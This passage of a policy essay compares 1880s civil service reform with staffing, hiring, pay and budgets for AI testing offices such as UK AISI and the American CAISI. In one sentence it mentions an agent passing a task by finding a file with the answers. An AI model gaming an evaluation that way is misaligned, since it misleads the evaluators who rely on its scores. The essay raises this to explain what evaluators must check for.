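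The record of civil service reform is mixed. *Civil Service Reform and Organizational Practices* (Moreira and Pérez, 2022) reports that an independent agency judged only 42 percent of 71 World Bank-funded reforms successful. The figure covers many kinds of reform in very different countries and does not isolate the effects of examinations or job protection, but it suggests that passing a merit law is easier than making it work.

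### Discrimination under merit rules

Measures of errors and revenue don't show how a merit system treats the people who work in it. Black Americans made real progress in the federal service after 1883. They regularly scored as well as white candidates in the examinations, and some reached senior white-collar posts. But merit hiring did not help every disadvantaged group. According to other work by Moreira and Pérez, the Act brought more "educated outsiders" into the Washington departments and fewer people from poorer backgrounds.

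In 1913 the new president, Wilson, sanctioned the segregation of the federal workforce. Aneja and Xu (2020), in *The Costs of Employment Segregation*, measured what followed, using staff registers from 1907 to 1921. The registers did not record race, so Aneja and Xu matched employees to the 1910 census. They then paired 2,545 of the 2,932 Black employees they had identified with white employees of the same sex and similar age who had worked in the same bureau for similar pay in 1911.

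After Wilson took office, the earnings gap between the paired groups widened by 6.9 percentage points, or by 3.4 points under a stricter method that allows for the ceiling Black employees may already have faced as they got older. Aneja and Xu prefer the lower figure, but it may understate the harm because segregation worked partly by blocking promotion. The gap did not widen in the same way when Roosevelt succeeded McKinley, or among comparable workers in private firms. Under Wilson, it grew most in the departments that segregated earliest and most aggressively, such as the Treasury and the Navy, and less in Agriculture and Labor, which at first resisted.

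Almost all of the widening in the racial pay gap came from moving Black employees into lower-paid jobs. Their education and experience earned them less than before, which suggests that the government was wasting their skills. The damage lasted long after Wilson left office. Black employees affected by segregation were 14 percentage points less likely than their white counterparts to own a home, and in 1940 their younger children still had less schooling and lower earnings. The estimates leave out most of the Post Office, the largest employer of Black federal workers, because the registers listed only its headquarters staff.

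The formal rules on merit hiring did not change while Wilson's administration segregated federal offices. From 1914 the government required applicants to attach a photograph, which made it easier to turn Black candidates away. Officials could do this because the examination only produced a shortlist, and they still chose whom to hire from it. The 1883 reform also left most decisions after hiring, such as assignments and promotions, to department heads. The administration presented segregation as a way to make offices more efficient by reducing friction between employees. The merit system was good at keeping party managers out of hiring, but it offered little defense against a discriminatory policy set by the administration itself.

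### Lessons for an AI testing office

The finding about staff continuity applies most directly to AI audit offices. The people who build a test of an AI model know which shortcuts they took, which results looked suspicious and why. Their successors have to work that out from notes, if there are any. An office with about a hundred technical staff, like UK AISI, has few people who can cover for a colleague who leaves, so losing a team after an election could do more damage there than it did at the New York post office.

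The reform reduced only the departures that follow a change of party. A similar reform would not stop an AI evaluator from leaving for a company that offers more money. Aneja and Xu describe postal pay as high enough to attract skilled workers, and it did not change noticeably with the reform, so protection from politics worked in offices that people already wanted to join and stay in.

Experience may also lose its value faster in an AI audit office. A postal clerk who had learned the mail routes could use that knowledge for years, but a test designed for last year's models may be too easy for this year's or miss the ability that now matters. Long service still helps with judgment and knowing how the companies operate, but an office that kept its staff without keeping their skills up to date would probably gain less than the post offices did.

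Careful selection of staff will probably matter more for AI evaluation than it did for mail, because far fewer people can do the work. The postal evidence cannot show how much careful selection would improve AI evaluation. The customs evidence shows that a practical examination can bring in better-qualified staff, but those examinations tested skills such as bookkeeping and weighing, where examiners knew the right answers in advance.

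It would also be much harder to tell whether a reform of a testing office had worked. It is easy to check whether a letter went to the right city, but if an evaluator wrongly concludes that a model cannot carry out a certain attack, the mistake may come to light only when someone uses the model to carry it out, or never. Counting completed evaluations would be worse than counting nothing, because it would reward quick and easy tests. A more useful check, suggested by the example of the railway clerks, would be to have people outside the office repeat a sample of its evaluations and record where the results differ. This would catch careless work, but not a danger that both teams had failed to think of.

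In 1890 the Civil Service Commission complained that the government had classified customs posts "by salary rather than by employment", which let collectors escape the merit rules by adjusting pay. An AI testing office will need to exempt some posts, since ordinary hiring rules were not written for this labor market, but a minister or a president's staff could fill any exempt post with a supporter. Defining exempt posts by the work they involve, and publishing how many there are, would make it harder to evade the rules as the collectors did.

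Aneja and Xu expect the gains from political insulation to depend on how senior the staff are and how much an agency's mission changes with the party in power. Both parties wanted the mail to arrive, but they may disagree about what an AI testing office should look for. A new administration had no legitimate claim to redirect the sorting of letters, but it does have one to redirect the work of a testing office if it wants different tests.

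## Choosing staff by test

An office that hires on merit has to define the job, advertise it, test the applicants, rank them and appoint someone. Defining the job was easy in 1883 because a customs clerk's work was widely understood. Few people outside the field know what an AI evaluator does, and an office that defines the job incorrectly will select for the wrong skills even if it tests and ranks applicants fairly.

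### What an AI evaluator does

Much of the work is building test suites, which are sets of problems with software that gives them to a model and scores the results. To test hacking ability, for example, an evaluator sets up a practice network with known weaknesses, connects the model to it and writes code to detect whether the model got in. In December 2025 the American office, then called CAISI, was looking for software engineers, AI researchers, cyber experts, biosecurity experts and structural biologists.

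The evaluator also has to draw out the model's best performance, a skill called elicitation. A model that fails with a careless prompt may succeed with clearer instructions, better tools or more attempts. An office that is bad at elicitation will report that a model lacks a dangerous ability that the model in fact has.

Evaluators then have a great deal to read, because a model working as an agent leaves a transcript of every command it ran, and a long task can fill hundreds of pages. They cannot tell from the score alone whether the model failed because the task was too hard or because a tool crashed, or whether it passed because it happened to find a file with the answers. Evaluators often have a second AI model do the grading, and CAISI lists checking that practice among its projects. A person still has to read enough transcripts to know when the grader is wrong.

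Evaluators must also spot flawed questions. If the answer key is wrong for ten questions in a hundred, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90, and a weaker model that shares the key's mistakes can score higher. Finally, evaluators write up their findings for officials who may never have run a model and who need to know how far to trust the result.

No recruit has to be good at all of this. The UK AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement that closed in September 2026, describes two roles. Research scientists choose the questions, design the experiments and are responsible for the conclusions, while research engineers build the systems the experiments need. The institute lets people move between the roles.

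### What an examination can measure

Examiners can test most of these skills directly if they know the right answers in advance. They can plant faults in a set of sound questions or transcripts and count how many a candidate finds, subtracting points for false alarms. To test elicitation, they can give every candidate the same model, weak prompt and computing budget, and measure how much the candidate improves the model's performance on questions the candidate has not seen. Writing is harder to mark, but two officials can grade a short briefing note without knowing who wrote it, and the gap between their grades shows how much the grade depends on the marker.

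Such exercises fit the 1883 requirement that examinations be practical. But they reward finding known faults, whereas the best evaluators find faults nobody knew about. Good judgment about which dangers to test for, or when to drop an unproductive line of work, takes months to show. Past research is some evidence of this judgment, and UK AISI asks for publications at leading conferences. But that favors people from organizations that publish, and a good security engineer may have published nothing.

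An examination cannot show whether someone will report an unwelcome result to a minister, or one about a former employer. An interviewer can ask about past conduct, but candidates can rehearse their answers. Probation, which the 1883 Act required, lets the office observe a recruit for longer, although the recruit may complete it without having to report such a result.

AI tools have made take-home coding tests less informative, because the results reflect both the candidate and whatever model the candidate used. UK AISI allows applicants to use AI for support but requires their examples to be true and come from their own experience. Banning AI tools from the test would make it less like the job. It seems better to supervise the test, give every candidate the same tools and log how each one uses them.

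### Written papers, self-ratings and skills tests

The United States moved far away from written examinations in federal hiring before partly returning to them. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's central personnel agency, once used a general written examination for professional and administrative jobs, but the government dropped it when settling a lawsuit over racial discrimination. The replacement, Administrative Careers with America, came in two versions, a new written examination and a questionnaire on which applicants rated themselves. In *Ending Use of Administrative Careers with America Assessments*, OPM director Scott Kupor (2026) writes that managers and applicants were dissatisfied with both versions from the start. He formally retired both in February 2026, by which time OPM knew of no agency that had used the written version since 2008.

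Self-rating became common across the government because it was cheap to run. Applicants rate their own skill at each task on a list, and the personnel office ranks them by their totals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Breaking Down the New Memos on Federal Hiring* says this system "disadvantages honesty and self-awareness". It would be especially bad at picking AI evaluators, because a person who has spent a year on elicitation knows how easily it goes wrong and may claim less skill than someone who first tried it last week.

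Congress set out to change this with the *Chance to Compete Act of 2024*, which became law on 23 December 2024. The Social Security Administration's *The President Signs S. 59, the "Chance to Compete Act of 2024"* (2025) reports that the Senate passed it by unanimous consent and the House by voice vote. The act's stated purpose is to replace hiring by degree with hiring by skill. Federal News Network's *More federal hiring reforms to come* explains that agencies must design assessments around the practical skills a job needs or, if they cannot, give their reasons for using an alternative.

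The act also gives subject-matter experts a larger part in hiring, so that a personnel officer who has never written code need not judge programmers alone. The U.S. Congress defined such an expert in the bill's text as an employee or selecting official of the hiring agency who understands the duties of the post. This works well for an agency that already employs specialists, but a new AI testing office may have none to help choose its first experts, and the definition does not let it simply appoint a professor to the role. Sharing tests between agencies might help. The act required OPM to study whether that was feasible, and OPM included the study in its *Chance to Compete Act of 2024 Consolidated Report to Congress* (2025).

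The Trump administration built on the act with the Merit Hiring Plan, which OPM and the White House Domestic Policy Council issued on 29 May 2025. The plan gave agencies until the end of that September to stop ranking applicants by self-rating. Under the current rule, in OPM's *Guidance on the Use of Self-Reported Assessments* (2026), agencies may still use a questionnaire to check that applicants meet the minimum requirements. But they must rank applicants with at least one validated assessment of job skills, such as a work sample, a skills test or a structured interview (one in which every candidate gets the same questions). Agencies need a waiver to rank by self-rating, except for seasonal work and the four lowest grades of the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale. OPM expects to grant waivers rarely.

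This is close to what the reformers of 1883 wanted, with better tests, but OPM requires skills tests for only some jobs in the excepted service, which consists of federal jobs filled outside the normal competitive rules. Where an agency hires under a law outside the main civil service statute, OPM only encourages testing. An AI testing office that used such a law to hire quickly could therefore do so without testing candidates' skills.

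OPM offers ready-made online assessments for 135 job series, according to its *Merit Hiring Plan Resources*, and in 2024 it published a list of the skills that AI work requires. These are useful for common occupations, but an office that wants ten people who can read agent transcripts will have to write its own test. OPM generally lets agencies do this without asking permission.

Under the early merit system, a manager chose from the three highest scorers. OPM's new "rule of many" instead lets each agency decide where to cut off the list. This is sensible for specialist jobs, since a difference of one or two marks on a new test means little. But a longer list gives managers more discretion, and in 1914 officials used their discretion to turn away Black candidates who had passed.

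AI models may soon help screen applicants. In August 2026 Kupor advised agencies that using AI to help evaluate applicants usually does not count as "high-impact", so they need not test the tool beforehand or monitor it for harm. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), the reasoning is that an official who independently reviews the evidence supplies the real basis for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that summaries and recommendations will clearly influence who gets hired. The objection is strong, because an official facing 500 applications has good reason to rely on the summary. An AI testing office should be more wary than most, since the model that screens its applicants may come from a company the new hires would be testing.

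### The question about the president's policies

The Merit Hiring Plan also added four short essay questions to most federal job applications. One asked applicants how they would "help advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities in this role", and told them to pick one or two orders or policies that were significant to them. Critics called this question a loyalty test.

OPM soon partly retreated. In June 2025 it warned managers against using the answers as an "ideological litmus test", according to Government Executive's *OPM deemphasizes 'favorite EO' essay following legal challenge* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Federal Hiring Office Walks Back Essay Questions for New Hires* adds that managers were not to score the answers and should treat them like a cover letter. In spring 2026 OPM confirmed that agencies had to include the questions for grades GS-5 to GS-15 but could not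 reject anyone for leaving them blank.

Officials could still read the answers. OPM's *Guidance on Agency Leadership Involvement in Implementing the Merit Hiring Plan*, issued in February 2026, requires a committee to review the chosen candidate's file, including any essay answers, and approve the selection before the agency makes an offer. Unscored answers are harder to police than scored ones because auditors have no score to check.

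Three unions sued in November 2025, calling the question a "thinly veiled" test of political loyalty (Government Executive, 2025). On 11 September 2026 George O'Toole, a federal judge in Boston, ordered the government to stop asking it. *US judge blocks Trump administration's 'loyalty' question for job applicants* (Raymond, 2026) reports that O'Toole noted the question had appeared in advertisements for crane operators and nuclear materials couriers. He thought the unions would probably show that the government had "no legitimate governmental interest" in applicants' political beliefs. OPM had defended the question as optional and said that agencies could not base hiring decisions on political beliefs.

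The order lasts while the case proceeds. More than 70,000 job postings had carried the question by the time it was issued, according to *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration's Unlawful Loyalty Question for Federal Job Applicants* (Santizo, 2026), a statement from one of the groups representing the unions. O'Toole found that he could not stop agencies from considering answers they already had, as *Judge halts 'favorite EO' question on federal job applications* (Wagner, 2026) reports. Two weeks later, OPM introduced a new question that is less about applicants' politics and more about their ability to follow instructions, according to *Following court order, OPM replaces "favorite EO" question for jobseekers* (Wagner, 2026).

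When Wilson wrote that officials should show "hearty allegiance" to the policy of the government they serve, he was describing their conduct in office, whichever party governed. That does not justify the original question, which asked applicants to show enthusiasm for one president's program before they were hired. The question would be especially damaging in an office that evaluates AI, because an administration's priorities may include a view on how dangerous AI is. Applicants who share that view would have the better answer, and the office would fill with people who expect the same test results. An administration worried about AI could do equal harm by asking applicants to explain their concern.

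### The British exception

UK AISI had a different problem because a normal civil service competition took too long. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates hiring in the British civil service, describes the case in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority*. The general rule is appointment on merit after fair and open competition. In 2024 AISI told the Commission that the people it wanted were among the most heavily recruited in their fields and were used to going from application to onboarding in a week.

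Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act allows the Commission to exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. AISI's parent department argued that the team had to form quickly for an urgent task and that the government had nobody elsewhere with the required AI skills.

The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals", which give permission to fill a defined type of post without open competition. The conditions covered the kind of role and how AISI recruited, including a requirement to hold technical interviews and behavioral interviews, where candidates describe how they acted in past situations. The pilot at first covered a small number of recruits. AISI reported on its use of the approvals, and the Commission checked that it met the conditions. Satisfied with the results, the Commission expanded the pilot, raised the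 number of exceptions the department could use, and later extended the approach to other organizations. It publishes every exception it approves at Pay Band 2 (director level) and above.

AISI's hiring remains demanding. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers*, applicants for technical jobs send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills assessments and go through two to four interviews, including one with the leadership. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for these jobs, but security vetting is more restrictive. The clearances that some roles need usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. Faster interviews would not help recent arrivals who need one of these clearances.

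Exceptions of this kind could let favoritism back in, much as the exempt posts in American customhouses did. Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, answers that it helped AISI "not by lowering standards" but by applying its principles flexibly. She is probably right about competence. A customs collector could put anyone into an exempt post, but AISI's recruits have to satisfy technical interviewers and an outside regulator can withdraw the exception, so a minister would have trouble placing an unqualified friend.

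Her answer is weaker on favoritism among qualified people. AI safety is a small field in which many researchers have worked or studied together. If an office skips open competition, its staff can hire able former colleagues and never learn that an equally able stranger would have applied. Interviews cannot correct this, because the stranger is never interviewed. Staff who all come from one company may also share its blind spots.

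The Commission's account gives no figures for how many people AISI hired under class approvals, how many failed the interviews or how the recruits performed. It is also a regulator's description of its own success, supported by a quotation from the institute that benefited. Publishing exceptions only from director level upward leaves out most of the researchers and engineers who run the tests. AISI does advertise technical jobs publicly, including the red-team posts of September 2026, which is a real safeguard. The Commission could strengthen it by publishing, for each class approval, how many people were hired, how many of them answered an advertisement and how many had previously worked with an interviewer.

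### A selection process for a team of ten

An office can keep open competition and still hire fairly quickly. Suppose it wants ten evaluators and 240 people apply. About 80 meet the minimum requirements and take a practical test, and the best 30 go on to interviews.

| Stage | Working days | Who judges | What goes on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the job and write the test | 10, before advertising | Two serving evaluators and an outside measurement expert | Task list, marking scheme, weights and cut-offs, all dated |
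| Advertise | 10 | Nobody | Where the notice appeared; applicants' declared ties to staff, politicians and AI companies |
| Check minimum requirements | 2 | A personnel officer and an evaluator | A reason for each rejection |
| Hold the practical test | 1 | Nobody | Numbered scripts and logs of AI use |
| Mark the test | 3 | Four evaluators, two per script, who do not see names | Both marks, entered before the markers confer |
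| Interview | 5 | Two panels, each with an evaluator, an outside expert and an official from another department | The questions, and each panelist's scores before discussion |
| Rank and choose | 1 | The head of the office | The ranking, and a reason for passing over anyone ranked higher |

In the four-hour test, candidates spend 50 minutes looking for planted faults in 40 questions, an hour on two agent transcripts, 90 minutes improving a model's score and 40 minutes writing a note to a minister about an uncertain result. The marking is manageable because reading 80 scripts twice, at half an hour per reading, takes 80 hours, or 20 hours for each of four markers. Each finalist has a one-hour technical interview and a one-hour behavioral interview, and each panel sits for six hours a day.

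Candidates hear the outcome 12 working days after the closing date. That is probably fast enough for many people, especially if the advertisement gives the dates. The offer has to be conditional on security checks, which can start as soon as the candidate accepts.

An outsider looking for favoritism would start with the declared ties. Suppose 12 of the 30 finalists had worked or studied with someone in the office. If ties made no difference and the finalists were otherwise alike, about four of the ten recruits would have such a tie. By chance alone, six or more would have one about 12 percent of the time, seven or more about 2 percent, and eight or more about 0.3 percent. The outsider could therefore detect gross favoritism from a single hiring round but could easily miss a favor to one or two friends.

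To detect favoritism in interviews, the auditor needs to compare each candidate's test and interview marks, because interviewers knew whom they were talking to, while markers did not know whose script they were reading. If candidates with personal ties consistently do better in the interview than their scripts would predict, and strangers do not, the panels need to explain the difference. The reason may be innocent, since some able people are slow at tests, so the file needs each panelist's own scores and reasons. The same comparison works for political ties and for former employees of a particular AI company. Pooling several rounds would make small biases easier to see.

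Someone outside the office has to hold these files. In Britain, the Civil Service Commission could do it. In the United States, the Office of Personnel Management is a poor choice because it put the question about the president's policies on application forms. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, would be more credible.

If the best candidates will not wait 12 days, the office can assess people as they apply, testing them on the second day, marking the test on the third, interviewing them on the fourth and deciding on the fifth. It then has to hire anyone who reaches a fixed standard, because there is no full list to rank. This favours people who hear about the job first, who are likely to be friends of the staff. The office could limit that advantage by filling three or four of the ten posts this way and keeping the rest for the open contest.

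## Pay and budget when industry pays several times more

A fast and fair contest does not help much if the winner then takes a better-paid job at an AI company. The reformers of 1883 hardly had to think about this, because federal clerkships paid well. In the 1880s, the four classes of clerks in the Washington departments earned $1,200, $1,400, $1,600 and $1,800 a year, though many women did similar work for $900. Factory workers averaged about $350, according to the 1880 census. Office workers are a fairer comparison, and the economist Paul Douglas later put the average for clerical staff in manufacturing and railroads at about $850 in 1890. A man in the lowest federal class who gave a tenth of his salary to the party still kept $1,080. The averages mix people of different ages in different cities, so the size of the federal advantage is uncertain, but they are consistent with Johnson and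 Libecap's view that federal wages were above the market.

The Pendleton Act could therefore leave pay alone, but later reformers changed how it was set. The Classification Act of 1923 tied each salary to the duties of the post instead of the person holding it, and a 1949 law turned this into the General Schedule. The purpose was equal pay for equal work, which made it harder for a department head to reward a friend. But salaries based on duties do not reflect what the holder could earn elsewhere.

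Competition with private-sector pay matters little for most federal jobs but a great deal for a few. The Congressional Budget Office found that in 2022 federal employees with no more than a high-school education earned about 17 percent more in wages than similar private workers, while those with doctorates or professional degrees earned about 29 percent less. The shortfall is much larger for AI researchers.

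### The gap for AI researchers

Pay for GS-15, the top grade of the General Schedule, was capped at $195,200 in Washington in 2025. A 1 percent raise lifted the cap to about $197,000 in 2026. Congress has tied the cap to the salary of mid-level political appointees. In 2025 a Washington employee reached it at the sixth of the grade's ten steps, so the last four steps brought no raise.

New PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the federal pay cap in total compensation, and senior researchers five times or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. At the 2025 cap, those multiples come to about $390,000 and $976,000, and the second is more than double the president's salary.

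The comparison is a little unfair to the government because it sets a company's whole package, including shares, against federal salary alone. But even if federal benefits were worth another 40 percent of salary and the company offered none beyond its package, the senior researcher would earn about three and a half times as much in industry, and the new PhD about 1.4 times as much. The Federation also has a reason to stress the gap, because it is arguing for a new laboratory outside the federal pay system. Still, the gap for senior people would remain large after any plausible correction.

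### Ways above the ceiling

Federal law has several exceptions to the General Schedule, and all of them stop well short of industry pay.

| Route | Top annual pay, 2025 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| GS-15 in Washington | $195,200 | The ordinary ceiling |
| Senior scientific and senior-level posts | $225,700 | Agency needs a certified system for appraising performance |
| Critical-position pay | $250,600 | 800 posts across the government |
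| NIST's critical technical experts | About $290,000 | 15 people |

Senior scientific posts are for outstanding researchers who do not manage large staffs. NIST already has them, and they are the most conventional way to pay a team leader more than a GS-15 salary.

Critical-position pay is for a post that requires extremely high expertise and is vital to the agency's mission. The agency has to persuade OPM, which consults the White House budget office, that it cannot otherwise recruit or keep an exceptional person. The president can approve a higher rate. An office that wanted thirty such posts would need almost 4 percent of the number allowed across the whole government.

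Agencies can also pay recruitment and retention bonuses of up to a quarter of salary for each year of service. For most employees, though, salary and bonuses together cannot exceed the $250,600 limit in a year, so someone at the GS-15 ceiling could receive at most $55,400 more.

The hiring route that allows the highest pay is also the narrowest. In the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, Congress let NIST appoint up to 15 "critical technical experts" outside the normal hiring rules and pay them as much as the vice president's official salary. This power expires in August 2027. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that two senators from each party introduced in February, would double the number to 30 and extend the power to the end of 2035. NIST has six laboratories as well as its AI center, so even 30 places might not leave many for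 people who test AI.

The British civil service uses a simpler method. UK AISI pays technical staff a base salary, which follows civil service grades, plus a "technical talent allowance". UK AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* explains that the allowance arrives in the normal paycheck and that staff can spend it as they like. In the institute's 2025 advertisements, total pay ran from £65,000 at the most junior technical level to £145,000 at the most senior, where the allowance (£76,230) exceeded the base (£68,770).

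The allowance leaves the civil service grades intact, which probably made it easier to approve. It also costs the government less than an equal rise in base pay, because the institute's pension contribution is 28.97 percent of base salary and excludes the allowance. At the top level, the institute contributes about £19,900. If the whole £145,000 counted, it would owe about £42,000.

At 2025 exchange rates £145,000 was worth a little over $190,000, or roughly the GS-15 ceiling. So the British office built its technical team while paying its best people about what an American agency can pay under ordinary rules. This shows that a government can recruit in this field without matching company pay, although London salaries are lower than San Francisco's and a researcher who wants to stay in Britain has fewer alternatives.

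### Separate scales and fees on industry

American financial regulators faced a similar problem, since banks and trading firms want the same lawyers and economists. Congress exempted the bank regulators from the General Schedule pay scale in 1989, after hundreds of savings institutions collapsed, and did the same for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission in 2002. Each agency sets its own scale but must consult the others and aim for comparable pay, which discourages them from bidding against one another for the same people.

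Financial regulators get their budgets from different places. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charges the banks it supervises twice a year, mostly according to their assets, and spends the money without an appropriation from Congress. The SEC collects fees on securities trades, but Congress still sets its budget every year. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission has a separate pay scale but no fee income. An AI testing office could therefore get the power to set its own pay without control over its budget, or the reverse.

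Fees look attractive for AI because the companies are few and rich. If five developers split an annual bill of $84 million equally, each would pay about $17 million. But an office with five payers cannot easily afford to lose one. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a bank regulator that Congress abolished after the 2008 financial crisis, was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised, and Washington Mutual alone supplied more than a tenth of its income. Institutions could also change regulators by changing their charter, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did when it moved to the thrift office in 2007. AI developers should not be able to choose which office audits them, and setting fees by a published formula would give the office less reason to keep any one company happy.

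### What the offices have to spend

CAISI's budget is reported as either $10 million or $15 million. The difference comes from a loan, according to a 2026 estimate of the center's needs by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The center also received a $10 million loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal government technology. The $15 million figure adds half of the loan to the 2026 appropriation.

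The larger figure overstates the center's position because a third of it is a temporary loan for a narrower purpose, developing ways to evaluate and safely adopt AI within the government. Without the loan, the center has a base of $11 million, according to the president's budget request for 2027. The request would add $16 million to test frontier systems quickly, evaluate Chinese models and assess progress in AI at home and abroad, for a total of $27 million.

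| Office | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | About $15 million in fiscal 2026 | Room for about 43 at IFP's cost per head |
| UK AISI | About £66 million a year in 2025 | More than 100 technical staff |
| EU AI Office | Drawn from wider European Commission programs | More than 125 in 2025, across all its work |

The headcounts are not directly comparable. The EU AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, but it also promotes research, robotics and business use of AI, so only some of its staff assess frontier models. CAISSI's 43 staff is a maximum, based on the assumption that it spends nothing on computing or contractors beyond ordinary overheads.

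IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on CAISI if it gave the center the same share of the government's budget that Britain gives its counterpart. That figure is a poor guide to what CAISI needs, because a cyberattack test costs about the same to build in either country, regardless of the government's total budget.

### IFP's estimate for a full center

IFP's own costing is more useful. IFP started with the tasks that the White House's AI plan and Lutnick's announcement had assigned to the center, talked to members of leading evaluation organizations, and compared its staffing figures with those of UK AISI and similar bodies. It then priced two versions.

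The limited version costs $26 million a year. It could run core tests on new American and foreign models for weapons, cyber and backdoor risks, and write basic standards, but it would have little capacity to work with industry or foreign partners. The 2027 request is almost exactly this size, although officials prepared it before the spring 2026 releases of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, both markedly better at hacking than earlier models.

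The full version costs up to $84 million:

| Work | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | $3.5 million |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitor the field and run evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Share findings, shape international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million |
| Support staff, overheads, contractors and computing | Up to about $32 million |

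IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for everyone and multiplies it by 1.8, a ratio taken from NIST's accounts, to cover benefits and the costs of running an agency. That gives about $350,000 per employee. The four budget lines for direct work total $52 million, enough for roughly 150 people. One support worker for every six to ten of them adds 15 to 25 more.

IFP then adds 10 percent for other overheads, and on top of that 10 percent for contractors and 8 percent for computing. Those ratios give a total of $74 million to $79 million, slightly below the headline $84 million, so the headline is best read as an upper estimate. Computing gets only about $5 million a year, which may be too little because good elicitation uses a lot of it.

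A second assumption is more doubtful. IFP expects the center's tests, once built, to run "for many years before needing major updates", so that engineers can move from building tests to running them. Benchmarks in this field have tended to stop being useful much sooner than that. If the tests need constant rebuilding, the engineers can't make that move, and the full center will need more people than IFP allows for. IFP also assigns few staff to testing general abilities because it says industry already does this well, though it concedes that the center should still check such results itself, as an auditor would certainly have to.

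The $84 million estimate would fund a center of the right size at government pay, so it also does not close the pay gap. It uses the GS-15 ceiling as a midpoint for technical staff, though IFP notes that senior researchers and team leaders will need more. IFP also acknowledges that a flat salary overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior technical hires.

### What it would cost to match industry

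A staff of 100, all paid the 2025 GS-15 ceiling, would cost $19.5 million a year in salaries. Doubling their pay would add another $19.5 million a year, and paying them five times as much would add $78.1 million.

An office would need to pay only some of its staff like senior researchers at an AI company. Suppose ten people lead the research and earn five times the ceiling, thirty earn twice the ceiling, and sixty earn the ceiling. The extra cost is $7.8 million for the ten and $5.9 million for the thirty, or $13.7 million altogether. That is a large sum for CAISSI but tiny for the federal government. IFP notes that its whole $84 million center would cost about as much as one F-35 fighter jet.

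Whether the obstacle is money or pay law depends on which posts are empty. With $15 million, the center can employ about 43 people at the legal pay ceiling. If the ceiling were lifted and the center paid twice as much, with other costs per person unchanged, it could afford 27. At five times the ceiling, it could afford 13. Lifting the ceiling without raising the budget would therefore mean a smaller office, which might be better but would be too small to test every major release.

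Money is therefore the tighter constraint on the number of evaluators, and the executive branch could relieve much of it without a new law. NIST's laboratories share an account of about $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can decide how to spend roughly 70 percent of it. Raising CAISSI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9 percent of that discretionary money. Other NIST laboratories would lose those funds, and their directors would object. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-time expenses, which could pay for computers or an initial set of tests but is poorly suited to permanent salaries.

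For the ten or so people who would lead the work, pay law is a tighter constraint than the budget. Paying all 15 of NIST's expert hires the maximum, rather than the GS-15 ceiling, would add only about $1.4 million in salaries. The center could probably find that money, but it could not lawfully use the authority for these expert hires to bring in a sixteenth person on the same terms or to pay anyone $400,000.

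Members of Congress have earned $174,000 a year since 2009, and many of them would find it awkward to vote to pay an evaluator five times that. This probably explains why even the generous exceptions stop near the salaries of the country's highest officials. It is also a reason to copy Britain's separate allowance for scarce skills, which is easier to defend than a new top grade.

A government can also offer things a company does not. The Federation of American Scientists reports that many top industry researchers have sought much lower-paid university posts because they want more freedom in their research. UK AISI advertises access to several frontier models before release, plenty of computing power, and the chance to publish. These also cost money, and an office that cuts computing to raise salaries may lose people who would have accepted less pay for interesting work.

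### Does higher pay attract the right people?

A common worry is that high pay attracts people who care about money and drives away those who want to serve the public. In a 2013 study, the economists Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi tested this in Mexico. A federal program was hiring community development agents for poor municipalities, and the economists randomly assigned recruitment sites to advertise a monthly wage of either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos. Applicants took tests of intelligence, personality and motivation.

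The higher wage drew applicants who were more able by these measures and no less inclined toward public service. More of the people offered a job accepted it. The economists estimated that 10 percent more pay would let the program hire about 20 percent more people. Higher pay also helped fill posts in less attractive municipalities, where candidates were otherwise likely to decline.

The study measured who applied and who accepted, but not how well they later worked. A 2020 paper by Nava Ashraf and colleagues followed recruits into the job in Zambia, where the government was creating a new post of community health worker. Recruitment posters stressed career prospects in some districts and service to the community in others. The pay was the same everywhere.

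The career posters attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average, but that difference was among the weaker applicants, whom the selectors turned down. The people hired through the career posters were more talented and just as public-spirited, and they did better work. They visited more households, more people used the local clinics, and the share of underweight children fell by about a quarter compared with the other districts.

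Erika Deserranno's 2019 experiment in Uganda points the other way. She told candidates for a village health job different things about its likely earnings. When they expected higher earnings, they inferred that the job did less for the community, and fewer of the most public-spirited people applied. Public-spirited recruits tended to stay longer and perform better. The job was new, so candidates used the pay to guess what kind of work it was.

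The three studies suggest that an office can safely offer better terms if it selects carefully and makes clear what the job is for. This fits AI evaluation fairly well, because an office can use skills tests to turn away weak applicants who come for the money, and few researchers would see a government testing office as a way to get rich. However, none of the experiments involved a choice between salaries as far apart as $195,000 and $976,000. The raise in the Mexican study was one-third, and a larger raise would not necessarily have a proportionally larger effect on hiring.

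Unequal pay within a team is also a risk. In a month-long experiment with manufacturing workers in India, published in 2018, Emily Breza, Supreet Kaur and Yogita Shamdasani paid some teams equally and others unequally. Unequal pay reduced output and attendance, except where workers could easily see that their better-paid colleagues produced more. An evaluator's productivity is hard to see, so someone earning $195,000 may not accept that a colleague is worth five times as much, particularly if both read the same transcripts.

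Setting pay individually also lets the head of an office reward favorites through salary, which the uniform scale was meant to prevent. Customs collectors in the 1880s evaded merit rules by adjusting salaries. A testing office could publish a few pay levels, have outside specialists assign each recruit to one, and report each year how many people are at each level. UK AISI already does part of this by advertising its pay levels.

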